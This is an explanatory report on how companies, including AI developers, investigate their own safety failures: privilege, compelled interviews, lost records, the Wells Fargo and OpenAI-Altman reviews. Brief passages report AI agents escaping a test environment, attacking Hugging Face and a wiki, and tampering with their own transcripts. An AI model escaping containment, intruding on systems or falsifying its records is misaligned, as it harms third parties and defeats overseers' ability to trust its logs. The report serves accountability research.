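# Internal investigations of AI developers' safety failures and the limits of compelled cooperation

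## What an internal investigation is and where its powers come from

An internal investigation is an inquiry into a company's conduct that the company itself runs or commissions. American companies open one when an audit finds suspicious payments, an employee complains, a product injures someone or a regulator starts asking questions. AI developers have opened them after a board dismissed a chief executive, after a robotaxi injured a pedestrian and, in 2026, after AI agents (programs that use a language model to plan and carry out computer tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' systems.

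The company under suspicion normally holds nearly all of the evidence. Its staff made the decisions, its servers store the email and logs, and it owns the system that failed. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, AI developers largely run and report the investigations of their own agents' break-ins, which critics see as a conflict of interest. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, goes further and says that, for now, the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Her own example suggests this is slightly overstated. Agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, hijacked a German wiki site, and OpenAI reportedly knew for months and kept quiet until independent researchers revealed it. Outsiders can sometimes discover an incident because it damages machines they can see,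 but they can rarely find out why it happened or who inside the company knew.

### Four kinds of inquiry

Inquiries into a company differ in who appoints the investigators, who pays them, who sets the scope (the dates, questions and systems they may examine) and who controls publication.

| Kind | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | Executives | The company | Executives | Executives |
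| Special committee with an outside law firm | The board | The company | The committee, within the board's mandate | The committee or the board |
| Invited investigation | The company, by agreement with outsiders | Depends on the agreement | The company, by agreement | The outsiders, within limits the company has set |
| Public inquiry with subpoena power | A statute or a public official | The public | The authority, within its legal powers | The authority, within secrecy rules |

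A management review is usually the quickest, since the investigators already have the passwords and know how the system works. OpenAI conducted one after agents it was testing escaped their test environment and, in July 2026, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a 37-page post-mortem in August, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes. The weakness of such reviews is that the investigators report to people whose decisions they may have to criticise.

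Jenner & Block's *CLE Relay Ethics in Investigations*, a set of training slides from the American law firm, advises that if suspicion reaches directors or executives, the lawyers' client should become the board's audit committee or a special committee, a small group of independent directors to whom the board delegates the inquiry. The outside law firm then answers to that committee, and the chief executive cannot call off the inquiry. But the company still pays the bill, and the directors may have approved the policies that failed, so the inquiry's independence is a matter of degree.

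In an invited investigation, a company brings in outsiders on terms it has agreed to and can refuse to renew. On the same day as OpenAI's post-mortem, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its own analysis of the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The report sets out the terms of the investigation. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information except the broad terms of the engagement. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the investigation's scope.

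METR also acknowledged that its access came by invitation. Its investigators knew that a report could discourage developers from inviting anyone in next time, and they say this influenced judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked instead for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. Failing that, the reader wanted legislation to make companies submit.

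A public authority can investigate a company without its consent by issuing a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over records that a court will enforce. Nolan reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the start of October 2026, and that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Congress also has subpoena power. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats have signalled that they will investigate AI firms over the hacks.

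Two bills from the autumn of 2026 would each create a standing board of investigators. Senator Ed Markey's bill would give a five-member board subpoena power and a duty to publish its findings, but no regulatory role, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The other, from Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres, would place a board inside the federal cybersecurity agency. That board would have no enforcement authority and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Both bills separate finding causes from punishment, presumably to encourage witnesses to talk more freely.

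### The steps of an investigation

American lawyers take much of their doctrine on internal investigations from the U.S. Supreme Court case *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In January 1976, independent accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a pharmaceutical manufacturer, had paid foreign officials to secure government business. They told the general counsel, Gerard Thomas, who consulted outside lawyers and the chairman. The Court's opinion contains a good record of the investigation that followed.

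The company's investigation began with a mandate from the chairman, who asked Thomas to determine the "nature and magnitude" of any payments to employees or officials of foreign governments. A mandate gives investigators authority inside the company because staff can see that the order comes from the top, but it also limits the investigation's scope. An instruction to measure payments does not cover whether the board ignored warnings about them. In the Hugging Face case, METR could not examine OpenAI's own investigation process or its planned repairs.

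A modern inquiry would next issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting records that may matter to an inquiry or lawsuit. Company lawyers send it to the people likely to have such records, and technical staff switch off automatic deletion and set aside the laptops of anyone who leaves. The duty to preserve records comes from the courts. Under the federal rules of civil procedure, a party that can foresee a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records. If it loses them intending to deprive its opponent of them, the judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party. A hold does not by itself establish what happened, and it protects records only from the day it goes out. It does little to preserve messages on an employee's private phone or in an app that erases them after a week.

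Where possible, investigators collect documents before the main interviews so that they know what to ask and can show witnesses their own emails. Documents are useful for establishing dates and who received a warning, but they are a poor guide to how the recipient understood it. They become a worse guide once an inquiry has begun and people know that someone will read what they write. Training material from ACC (2023), the association of in-house company lawyers, includes the caution "No new bad emails".

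In the Upjohn investigation, Thomas's team first sent every foreign general and area manager a questionnaire signed by the chairman, with answers to be returned directly to Thomas. The team then interviewed the recipients and some 33 other officers and employees. Interviews can supply motive and context that no document contains. But witnesses can also remember selectively, in their own favor, so an investigator checks each account against the documents and against what colleagues said separately.

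An inquiry into bribes can rely mostly on email and interviews. An inquiry into a machine's failure also needs a technical reconstruction, in which engineers work out the sequence of events from logs, code and sensor recordings. The reconstruction can establish what the system did, often to the second, and so show that a witness was mistaken. Investigators still need the email and interviews to find out whether a manager understood the risk beforehand.

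Findings tend to come out before they are complete. Upjohn disclosed certain payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, on 26 March 1976, less than three months after the accountants' discovery. In July it amended the filing to disclose more. Similarly, in 2026, OpenAI's understanding of the Hugging Face attack was still changing while METR's investigators were on its premises. An early report is best read as a statement of what the company knew, or was willing to say, at the time.

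Whoever commissioned the investigation can release the whole report, a summary or nothing, unless a law requires disclosure. Upjohn reported the payments and gave the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a list of everyone its lawyers had questioned, but withheld their answers.

### An employer's pressure and the state's

A company investigating itself can do some things more easily than the police can. It owns the servers and work accounts, so it can generally search them without a judge's approval. It can also order employees to sit for an interview and dismiss those who refuse, which takes little justification in most of the United States. The employees' cooperation is compelled in this sense, although the only penalty for refusing is the loss of their job.

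A company's power to compel cooperation extends little further than its current employees. Seven of the 86 people whom Upjohn's lawyers interviewed had already left the company, and they took part voluntarily. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank at Wells Fargo, declined on her lawyer's advice to speak to the board's investigators about the bank's sham accounts. Outside directors hold no job from which the chief executive could dismiss them. Contractors and other firms owe only the cooperation their contracts require, and another company that suffered an attack may prefer to keep its logs for its own lawsuit. A company that dismisses an employee during an inquiry therefore gives up most of its hold on a witness.

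An employee who lies to company lawyers risks dismissal but has not committed perjury, which requires an oath or its legal equivalent. A witness under subpoena normally testifies under oath and can go to prison for a false answer. A court can also fine or jail people who ignore a subpoena, whether or not they work for the company. But the constitutional right to silence binds only the government, and a private employer can dismiss an employee who stays silent. The company may therefore get answers from current staff that a prosecutor could not.

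### Privilege and the Upjohn warning

The ruling that still governs this area arose from Upjohn's refusal to give the IRS its questionnaires and its lawyers' interview notes. The IRS had issued a summons for them in November 1976. Upjohn relied on attorney-client privilege, the right to keep confidential communications with a lawyer, made to obtain legal advice, out of legal proceedings. A federal appeals court held that the privilege covered only the "control group", the senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice. The judges feared that a wider privilege would create a broad "zone of silence" over corporate affairs.

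The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 1981. It reasoned mainly that middle-level and junior employees can get a company into serious legal trouble, so they have the facts its lawyers need. Under the control-group test, lawyers who interviewed these employees would be creating evidence for the other side, but without the interviews they might never learn what happened. The government argued that fear of liability gives companies enough reason to consult lawyers anyway. The Court answered that the depth and quality of their investigations would still suffer.

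The Court also held that privilege protects communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts, and later investigations have depended on this distinction. Nobody can make an employee disclose what she told the company's lawyer about a payment, but she cannot refuse to say whether she made the payment merely because she also told the lawyer. The IRS had the list of names and had already interviewed about 25 of the people on it. In the Court's view, the privilege left the government no worse off than if the lawyers had never questioned the employees.

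That is right as a statement of law, but in practice the two positions can differ. The government complained that the witnesses were scattered across the globe and that Upjohn had forbidden its employees to answer questions it considered irrelevant. Memories also fade, and the company's lawyers had interviewed the employees first. The gap is larger for anyone without a subpoena, such as a journalist, a customer or a rival's safety team. They have no means of putting the question to the employee again, so a privileged interview is closed to them.

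The Court also gave strong protection to the lawyers' own notes under the work-product doctrine, which covers material that lawyers prepare in anticipation of litigation. Thomas's notes mixed the witnesses' answers with his beliefs about their importance, and the Court required a far stronger showing of need before anyone could make him hand them over. Jenner & Block's slides accordingly advise lawyers to include their thoughts and impressions in every written account of what a witness said, and to describe the whole investigation in the engagement letter as legal advice. ACC recommends that lawyers also hire the outside vendors where privilege is a concern. These practices protect the client, but they also mean that the best surviving record of an interview may be a lawyer's summary that is full of opinion and that few people outside the company will see.

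This left the employee talking in confidence to a lawyer who was not hers. The Court prescribed no remedy, but lawyers later devised the Upjohn warning. The interviewer explains that the lawyer represents the company and not the employee, that the conversation is privileged, and that the privilege belongs to the company, which alone decides whether to disclose what she says. An American Bar Association task force that began work in 2008 set out recommended practice. Eglash, Greenberg and Levenson (2010), in *Avoiding The Perils and Pitfalls of Internal Corporate Investigations*, describe the difficulty as representing the company zealously without misleading its employees.

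The warning matters because companies do hand interviews over. The ABA Criminal Justice Section Newsletter (2007) advised company lawyers to assume that their client would one day waive the privilege and give their work to the government. An employee who understands this has good reason to be careful, and Anti-Corruption Report's *Crafting and Delivering Effective Upjohn Warnings* raises the concern that a solemn warning at the start of an interview may make people less forthcoming. The usual claim that privilege encourages candour therefore needs some qualification, because privilege encourages the company to ask questions, but employees answer largely because they want to keep their jobs.

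Many versions of the warning also tell the employee not to disclose the substance of the interview to anyone except her own lawyer, a restriction Clabby lists in *Keep This Between Us—and the Government*. Employers can make this restriction too broad. KBR, an engineering and military contractor, used a form that threatened employees with discipline, including dismissal, if they discussed the interview or its subject matter with third parties without clearance from company lawyers. The SEC feared that such wording would stifle whistleblowers. The Bloomberg Law version of Clabby's article reports that in 2015 KBR paid a $130,000 penalty and agreed to change its practice, without admitting wrongdoing.

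### What is different about AI developers

An AI developer has kinds of evidence that Upjohn did not. The most useful is the transcript, the recorded sequence of an agent's reasoning, actions and tool results in one run. The developer also has the training data and the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. With the weights, investigators can put the same model back into the same situation, change one detail and see whether it acts differently, which is impossible with a human witness. METR used the free credits to run experiments on OpenAI's models as part of its inquiry.

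METR has since argued that AI companies should log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst of them in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the central questions would be what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment conditions produced them. Transcripts alone are unlikely to answer the second question. Investigators would also need evidence about how the company trained the model, which is among the information developers least want competitors to see, so trade secrecy is a barrier in addition to legal privilege.

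The quantity of material is also a problem. METR had well over a thousand extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The system under investigation may also have tampered with the record, as agents had done in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. A litigation hold doesn't protect against that, because it preserves false entries along with true ones. To detect the false entries, investigators need a second record that the agent could not write to, such as the logs of the machine that received its commands.

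## When executives decline to speak or records are gone

Carrie Tolstedt refused to talk to the investigators at Wells Fargo. Her case is from banking, not AI, but it is useful because federal prosecutors and a regulator with subpoena power later examined much of the same conduct. Readers can therefore compare what the company's directors concluded without her with what came out afterwards.

### What the directors could establish without her

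For years, Wells Fargo branch employees had met aggressive sales goals partly by opening accounts that customers had not authorised. In September 2016, soon after the bank settled with two federal regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney, its independent directors appointed four of their members to investigate. According to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), their law firm, Shearman & Sterling, interviewed 100 people, mostly senior managers, and searched more than 35 million documents, including material from over 300 people. Its lawyers also read the results of hundreds of the bank's own interviews with junior staff. A forensic firm, FTI Consulting, had direct access to the account and personnel databases. Management saw no findings until two days before publication.

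The committee was less independent than this suggests. One member, Enrique Hernandez, chaired the board's risk committee, according to a California State Assembly briefing, and had sat through presentations that the investigation later criticized. The directors published their report two weeks before a shareholder meeting, when the voting adviser ISS was recommending votes against all four of them, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017). American Banker's *Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look* adds that Shearman & Sterling was also defending the directors in a related shareholder lawsuit. Lawyers for the bank's former chief auditor pressed that objection, though he had an interest in discrediting the findings. The conflict matters more for the directors' fairly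 mild findings about the board than for findings about Tolstedt that rest on her own emails.

Tolstedt had run the retail division, known as the Community Bank, since 2007. The directors noted in a footnote that she had refused to be interviewed, on legal advice.

The directors still learned a good deal from documents and other witnesses. In 2004 Tolstedt wrote to John Stumpf, later the chief executive, that a bank which rewarded its staff on daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". In 2012 a regional head discussed sales pressure with the bank's chief risk officer, and Tolstedt told the regional head to stop speaking to him. By late 2013 Tolstedt had seen figures showing that the division dismissed about 1% of its staff each year for sales violations, and she took them as good news. The directors could therefore be fairly confident that she knew about the misconduct, but they had much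 less evidence about her reasons.

The directors' account of a May 2015 paper for the board's risk committee shows the difficulty most clearly. A draft disclosed the 1% figure, but the division's executives and company lawyers removed it during a call. Every participant the investigators interviewed claimed not to remember the discussion or the reason for the removal. From emails, the directors judged it most likely that Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's risk officer, had argued that the figure was unreliable and that Tolstedt had backed her. The head of internal investigations had defended the data. The committee then heard of 230 dismissals, although the bank's own investigators had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014.

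The emails could not show whether Tolstedt believed the argument about reliability. The directors found that she and Russ Anderson had worked to keep dismissal figures from the board, but could only guess why. They thought the two had "likely" wanted freedom to fix the problem on their own terms and had not meant to encourage misconduct. The directors attached the footnote about Tolstedt's refusal to their sentence about motive, noting that she had given no explanation of her own.

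An interview with Tolstedt might not have settled the matter either. Matthew Raphaelson, who set the division's sales goals, told the investigators that he had not known of high numbers of dismissals, but his 2013 emails showed that he knew of about 1,000 a year and considered that low. His denial at least gave the investigators a statement to test against the documents, but Tolstedt gave them no such statement. Her lawyers rejected the findings and predicted that "a full and fair examination of the facts" would reach a different conclusion, according to Fox Business' *Former Wells Fargo retail chief rejects board report on sales scandal*.

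### What the regulator and prosecutors added

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had the subpoena power that the directors lacked, but it didn't get Tolstedt's account either. According to the OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition*, which opened its case in January 2020, she testified but invoked the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination and refused to answer any substantive question. Enforcement lawyers reported the same of Russ Anderson, according to an order from OFIA (2020), the office whose judges hear bank regulators' cases.

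The subpoenas got more out of other people. In May 2015 Stumpf wrote to a colleague that the sales misconduct was "not systemic." Under oath, he later agreed that it had been systemic since the early 2000s and that Tolstedt bore significant responsibility for it. He was agreeing with a lawyer's leading questions about a dictionary definition of "systemic", which weakens the testimony, but it was still a concession from the man who had been her strongest supporter.

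The directors had described the division's leaders as failing to recognise that their sales model was the cause of the misconduct. The OCC alleged that the leaders knew, tolerated the misconduct because the model was profitable, and designed controls to catch only the worst cases. Those allegations against Tolstedt were never tested at a hearing. In March 2023 she agreed to a $17 million penalty and a ban from the banking industry, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Wells Fargo Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty to Obstructing Bank Examination*.

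Her criminal case went further on the same May 2015 paper. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Carrie L. Tolstedt* (2023), she admitted knowing by April 2015 that at least 1,000 to 1,200 employees a year were losing their jobs or resigning under investigation for sales misconduct. She also admitted knowing that the bank investigated only a small part of the activity its monitoring flagged, and that the paper would go to the OCC. She admitted that she "corruptly obstructed" the OCC's examination by seeking to minimise the problem. These admissions answer much of what the directors could not settle about her intent, and suggest that their guess about her motive was generous, at least for this paper.

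The plea agreement's factual statement, negotiated to support a single charge, does not explain why Tolstedt wanted the problem to look smaller. At sentencing in September 2023, Judge Josephine Staton inferred that it was "highly likely" Tolstedt was protecting her lucrative job, according to American Banker's *No prison for Tolstedt in Wells Fargo scandal*. Staton also observed that the OCC seemed to have had the missing information from another source. She imposed three years of probation, including six months of home confinement. The plea agreement did not require Tolstedt to testify or help investigators, and in court she apologised briefly without explaining herself.

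Her guilty plea does not mean the directors should have read her silence as a confession. A careful lawyer would probably have told an innocent client to stay silent too, since Wells Fargo could have passed anything she said to prosecutors, so her refusal was poor evidence of guilt. A criminal jury may not hold a defendant's silence against her, but in civil cases the Supreme Court has allowed an unfavourable inference where there is other evidence against the person who stays silent (*Baxter v. Palmigiano*, 1976). Neither rule binds a committee of directors, but the civil one is a sensible guide because it treats silence as a supplement to other evidence.

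### When the employer's threat becomes the state's

The Fifth Amendment does not restrain a private employer, but that changes when the government directs the employer's questions. Chief Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan dealt with such a case in *United States v. Connolly* in May 2019.

American authorities suspected that bank traders had manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Deutsche Bank hired the law firm Paul Weiss to investigate, and the firm interviewed the trader Gavin Black, who would have lost his job if he had refused. Prosecutors later charged Black with fraud, and he argued that the state had in effect forced him to speak.

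McMahon first asked whose investigation it was. She thought the bank could choose only its "level of cooperation", because the consequences of refusing outright would have been "draconian". According to Maimin's *What Gov't Outsourcing Ruling Means for Investigations*, McMahon found that the authorities had directed Paul Weiss to do everything they would have done themselves, and had specifically told the firm to interview Black. NYU Compliance & Enforcement's *U.S. v. Connolly* (2019) notes that she contrasted this with an inquiry that a board commissions, and wrote that the bank's investigation was internal "by no standard known to this Court".

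Once she had attributed the interviews to the government, the threat of dismissal counted as a threat by the state. She relied on *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), in which the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using statements that police officers had made under threat of losing their jobs. Black's answers were therefore compelled, and prosecutors could not use them against him, directly or as leads to other evidence.

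This did Black little good at the time. Prosecutors must show that their case does not depend on compelled statements, and McMahon denied him relief because she found that they had not used his. The outcome could easily have been different if they had. Meyer, Clark and colleagues (2019), whose law firm won *United States v. Allen*, point out that McMahon had drawn heavily on that case. In it, an appeals court threw out fraud charges against another former bank employee because a key prosecution witness had read testimony that a British regulator had compelled from the defendants.

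In January 2022 the appeals court reversed the convictions of Black and his co-defendant, Matthew Connolly, on the separate ground that prosecutors had failed to prove that either man committed a crime (Feldberg and Carwile, 2024). McMahon's reasoning about the interviews remains one trial judge's view, which other courts may follow or ignore. Prosecutors still have reason to take it seriously. Cleary Gottlieb, another law firm, warns that they could lose evidence or even an indictment if they outsource an investigation.

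The ruling does not stop a company from questioning its employees or dismissing those who refuse to answer. But it gives companies and prosecutors a reason to keep their investigations separate. If federal prosecutors chose the witnesses for an AI developer's inquiry and the developer threatened to dismiss anyone who stayed silent, the board might learn what happened, but prosecutors might be unable to use the answers.

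### Levers on people who have left

A company can't threaten to fire witnesses who have already left, so it has to rely on contracts and money to get their cooperation. Layoffs can create this problem during an investigation, and Cruise, the robotaxi company, cut staff while its inquiry was still running.

A company's most direct way to secure a departing executive's help is a cooperation clause in her severance contract, under which it pays her partly in return for a promise to help with later inquiries. If she breaks the promise, the company can stop paying or sue, but it will struggle to prove what her missing account was worth, and a court is unlikely to force her to sit for a private interview. The company also cannot use the clause to stop her from reporting misconduct to regulators. And it has to get her signature before relations break down, when it may not yet know that it will need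 her help.

A company has more leverage when it still holds an executive's pay, and Wells Fargo used this leverage with Tolstedt. On 25 September 2016 the board cancelled about $19 million of her unvested shares and decided that it had cause to dismiss her. It offered to withdraw the dismissal notice if she agreed within two days not to exercise her stock options until the investigation ended, and she agreed. In April 2017 the board cancelled the options, then worth about $47.3 million.

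Under the arrangement, the board could still take the money away, but the directors mention no promise by Tolstedt to answer questions. They could perhaps have asked for one, but she probably would have refused, since she declined an interview while they were deciding what would happen to her options. Someone who may face prosecution may value silence more than even $47 million. The directors also justified the forfeiture by her conduct in the job, so it penalized her for that conduct and gave her no clear reward for talking.

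Recovering money already paid to an executive usually depends on the terms of the original award. Wells Fargo clawed back about $28 million it had paid Stumpf under an earlier share grant. Federal rules require listed companies to recover some executive bonuses after they correct their accounts, but those rules do not cover a refusal to be interviewed. Paying for cooperation also gives witnesses a financial reason to tell the directors what they want to hear.

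Companies commonly pay for their executives' lawyers, but a board often cannot withhold that money to make an executive talk. Many companies have promised in their bylaws to cover legal fees for former officers as well as current ones, and Delaware law, which governs many American companies, generally prevents them from withdrawing the promise after the events in question. Government pressure to cut off fees can also jeopardize a prosecution. In *United States v. Stein* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 former partners and employees of KPMG because prosecutors had pushed the accounting firm to limit and cut off their legal fees.

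### Google's deleted chats

When a witness won't talk, investigators rely more on records, but those may be gone. Courts have examined this problem closely in antitrust cases against Google. The company's internal chat program deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless someone turned on the history setting. After Epic Games sued over Google's app store in 2020, Google sent a litigation hold to several hundred employees but left the automatic deletion running. It told the employees to save relevant chats themselves and did not check whether they did.

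In March 2023, in *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation*, Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to keep them from its opponents. Google had earlier assured the court that it was preserving the relevant evidence, but had not mentioned the chats. At the trial late that year, Donato told jurors that they were allowed but not required to infer that the lost messages would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic. Jurors do not give reasons for a verdict, so it is impossible to know how much the inference influenced them.

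Two judges considered the same practice in the government's cases and imposed no penalty. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search, decided that sanctions would not change the result, but warned that a company which leaves preservation to its employees does so at its own peril. Judge Leonie Brinkema, who found Google liable over its advertising technology in April 2025, thought its conduct might well deserve sanctions, but she had reached her decision on the evidence that survived. An inference from lost records is most useful when the surviving evidence doesn't settle the question, but in both of these cases it did.

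The inferences an investigator can reasonably draw from a missing record also depend on when it disappeared. If a company routinely erased messages before it could foresee a lawsuit or inquiry, it normally broke no duty to preserve them, and their absence is no evidence of what they contained. If the company kept messages for only a day, the investigator can still ask why. A wish to avoid future lawsuits would be some evidence of the company's attitude to scrutiny, but not of what any particular message said.

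Deletion is more serious after the duty to preserve records begins, but the federal rules distinguish carelessness from intent. A court first asks whether the information can be recovered from somewhere else. If the company carelessly destroyed it for good, the judge may only make up for the harm to the other side. The judge may presume that the messages were unfavourable only if the company deleted them deliberately, and even then the presumption is too general to justify a finding that a named executive received a specific warning on a specific day.

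The rules on lost evidence do not apply to things people never wrote down, because there was no record to preserve. Mehta was struck by how far Google went to avoid creating a paper trail, including training employees in what not to put in writing. But people also phone instead of writing because it is quicker. The absence of a note means little unless a rule or settled habit required one, or somebody recorded the decision to avoid it. Russ Anderson recorded such a decision at Wells Fargo. When colleagues wanted a fuller account of the sales problem in a presentation, she objected that regulators would review the slides. "I'd rather we did that verbally," she wrote, in an email that the directors' lawyers later found.

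## The law firm review of Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI

The Wells Fargo directors published a detailed report even though they lacked their most important witness. The law firm OpenAI hired to review the dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, could speak to many of the people involved, but the public got only a summary of about 400 words. Some of those people later testified in a lawsuit, so readers can now check parts of the summary.

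### The dismissal and the committee

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI dismissed Altman and removed him and Greg Brockman, the company's president, as directors. The board said in a public post that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Fortune (2024) reported that Brockman, who chaired the board, did not know about the plan and quit the company.

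Microsoft, which had invested some $13 billion, learned of the dismissal only at the last minute. According to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*, more than 700 employees joined investors and Altman in campaigning to reverse the decision. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire both men. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on.

Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former U.S. Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. Taylor became chair, and he and Summers led the special committee that retained the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023.

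Neither man had taken part in the dismissal, and Sutskever later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. But they had a stake in the outcome. They owed their seats to a settlement that included Altman's return, and he had been back in charge for more than two weeks when they hired the firm. Concluding that he should go would have reopened a crisis in which most of the staff had threatened to leave. This doesn't show that they steered the review, but it is a reason to want evidence beyond their word for its conclusions.

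### What the firm found and what the directors concluded

OpenAI published the committee's summary on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale's findings are public only through this description by its client. OpenAI reported that the firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with former directors, their advisers and company executives. The firm examined the management and governance issues that people had raised with the former board and others that it identified itself.

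WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the former board and Altman had led to the dismissal. It judged that the November post accurately described the board's decision and reasoning. The firm also found that the dismissal was not caused by worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.

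WilmerHale was more critical of the procedure. It found that the former directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

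The committee of directors, rather than the law firm, recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and it expressed full confidence in them. The board endorsed the decision and shared the committee's confidence, and Altman rejoined the board. Taylor announced that the directors had unanimously found the two men to be "the right leaders for OpenAI".

Some journalists conflated the two sets of conclusions. The Verge's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI's board after investigation into sudden firing* attributed the "right leaders" judgment to WilmerHale's interviews and document review. The Japan Times (2024) wrote that the inquiry had cleared Altman of any wrongdoing that would have mandated his dismissal. This is close to the firm's wording, but "cleared" suggests an acquittal. Conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one, and WilmerHale found that the directors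 were entitled to choose.

The finding about the November post is also limited to the directors' motives. The firm accepted that lack of candour was their real reason for acting, but its summary contains no finding on whether Altman had misled them and no example of anything he had told the board. The summary's list of rejected causes covers statements to investors, customers and business partners but omits statements to the board, which were what the directors had complained about.

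### Who cooperated and whether a full report exists

OpenAI wrote that "many" employees had cooperated, along with current and former directors. It did not say how many employees the firm had approached, or whether anyone had refused. An important refusal may have gone unreported, or the firm may not have needed to interview everyone. The committee could have settled this without naming anyone by publishing the number of requests and refusals. The Wells Fargo directors went further and disclosed that Tolstedt had refused.

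The firm heard from at least three of the four directors who had removed Altman. Sutskever testified that the firm had interviewed him. Toner and McCauley responded to the summary with a joint statement, which said they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable. They also said they hoped the new board would hold OpenAI to its mission. OpenAI did not say whether the firm had interviewed Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman.

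*An OA update*, written shortly before the review ended, relays unverified hearsay that the investigators were not offering witnesses confidentiality and were looking narrowly at the firing. The lack of confidentiality would be unremarkable if true, since the privilege in such interviews belongs to the company. Even so, an employee would have had good reason to be careful about criticising a chief executive who had just regained his job.

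It remains unclear whether WilmerHale ever wrote a full report. While the review was under way, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* called this a key question. In the summary, OpenAI said only that the firm had briefed the committee several times on its progress and conclusions. According to Techzine, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that no written report came out and that six people involved in the inquiry thought it seemed designed to limit transparency.

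WilmerHale may have written a report that very few people have seen, or it may have delivered its findings orally. OpenAI said that the committee knew the findings and that the board had relied on the committee's recommendation and the record WilmerHale had developed. It did not say what the other directors had read or heard. An oral briefing leaves fewer documents for an opponent to demand in court, but also fewer for a later board to check.

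### The argument over confidentiality

Lawyers would generally have advised OpenAI to publish little. Jason de Bretteville, who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that boards favour law firm investigations because attorney-client privilege protects the problems they uncover from disclosure, and that publicising the findings is generally against a company's interests. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now ran a competing AI company, had also sued OpenAI about a week before the summary appeared. A full report could have given him evidence and weakened OpenAI's claim to privilege over related material. It might also have identified employees who had criticised Altman and still worked for him.

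These are good reasons to withhold interview notes and names, but weaker ones for not saying whether Altman had misled the board. The committee could have answered that without identifying any witness. OpenAI's board also had a public mission to protect, not just the company's commercial interest.

OpenAI weakened its case for secrecy by using the findings in public arguments. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, making it "basically impossible" for directors to know how well those processes were working, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims 'toxic atmosphere' and 'outright lying' prompted Altman coup*. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* describes an article in The Economist in which she and McCauley accused him of resisting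 oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying".

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine, rejecting the former directors' claims and citing WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal had not arisen from product safety concerns. They added that Altman had been "highly forthcoming" during six months of nearly daily contact (Reuters, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, 2024). Their experience is some evidence of his candor, but little evidence of how he had treated the previous board, because he had good reason to be open with directors who had just reviewed his dismissal.

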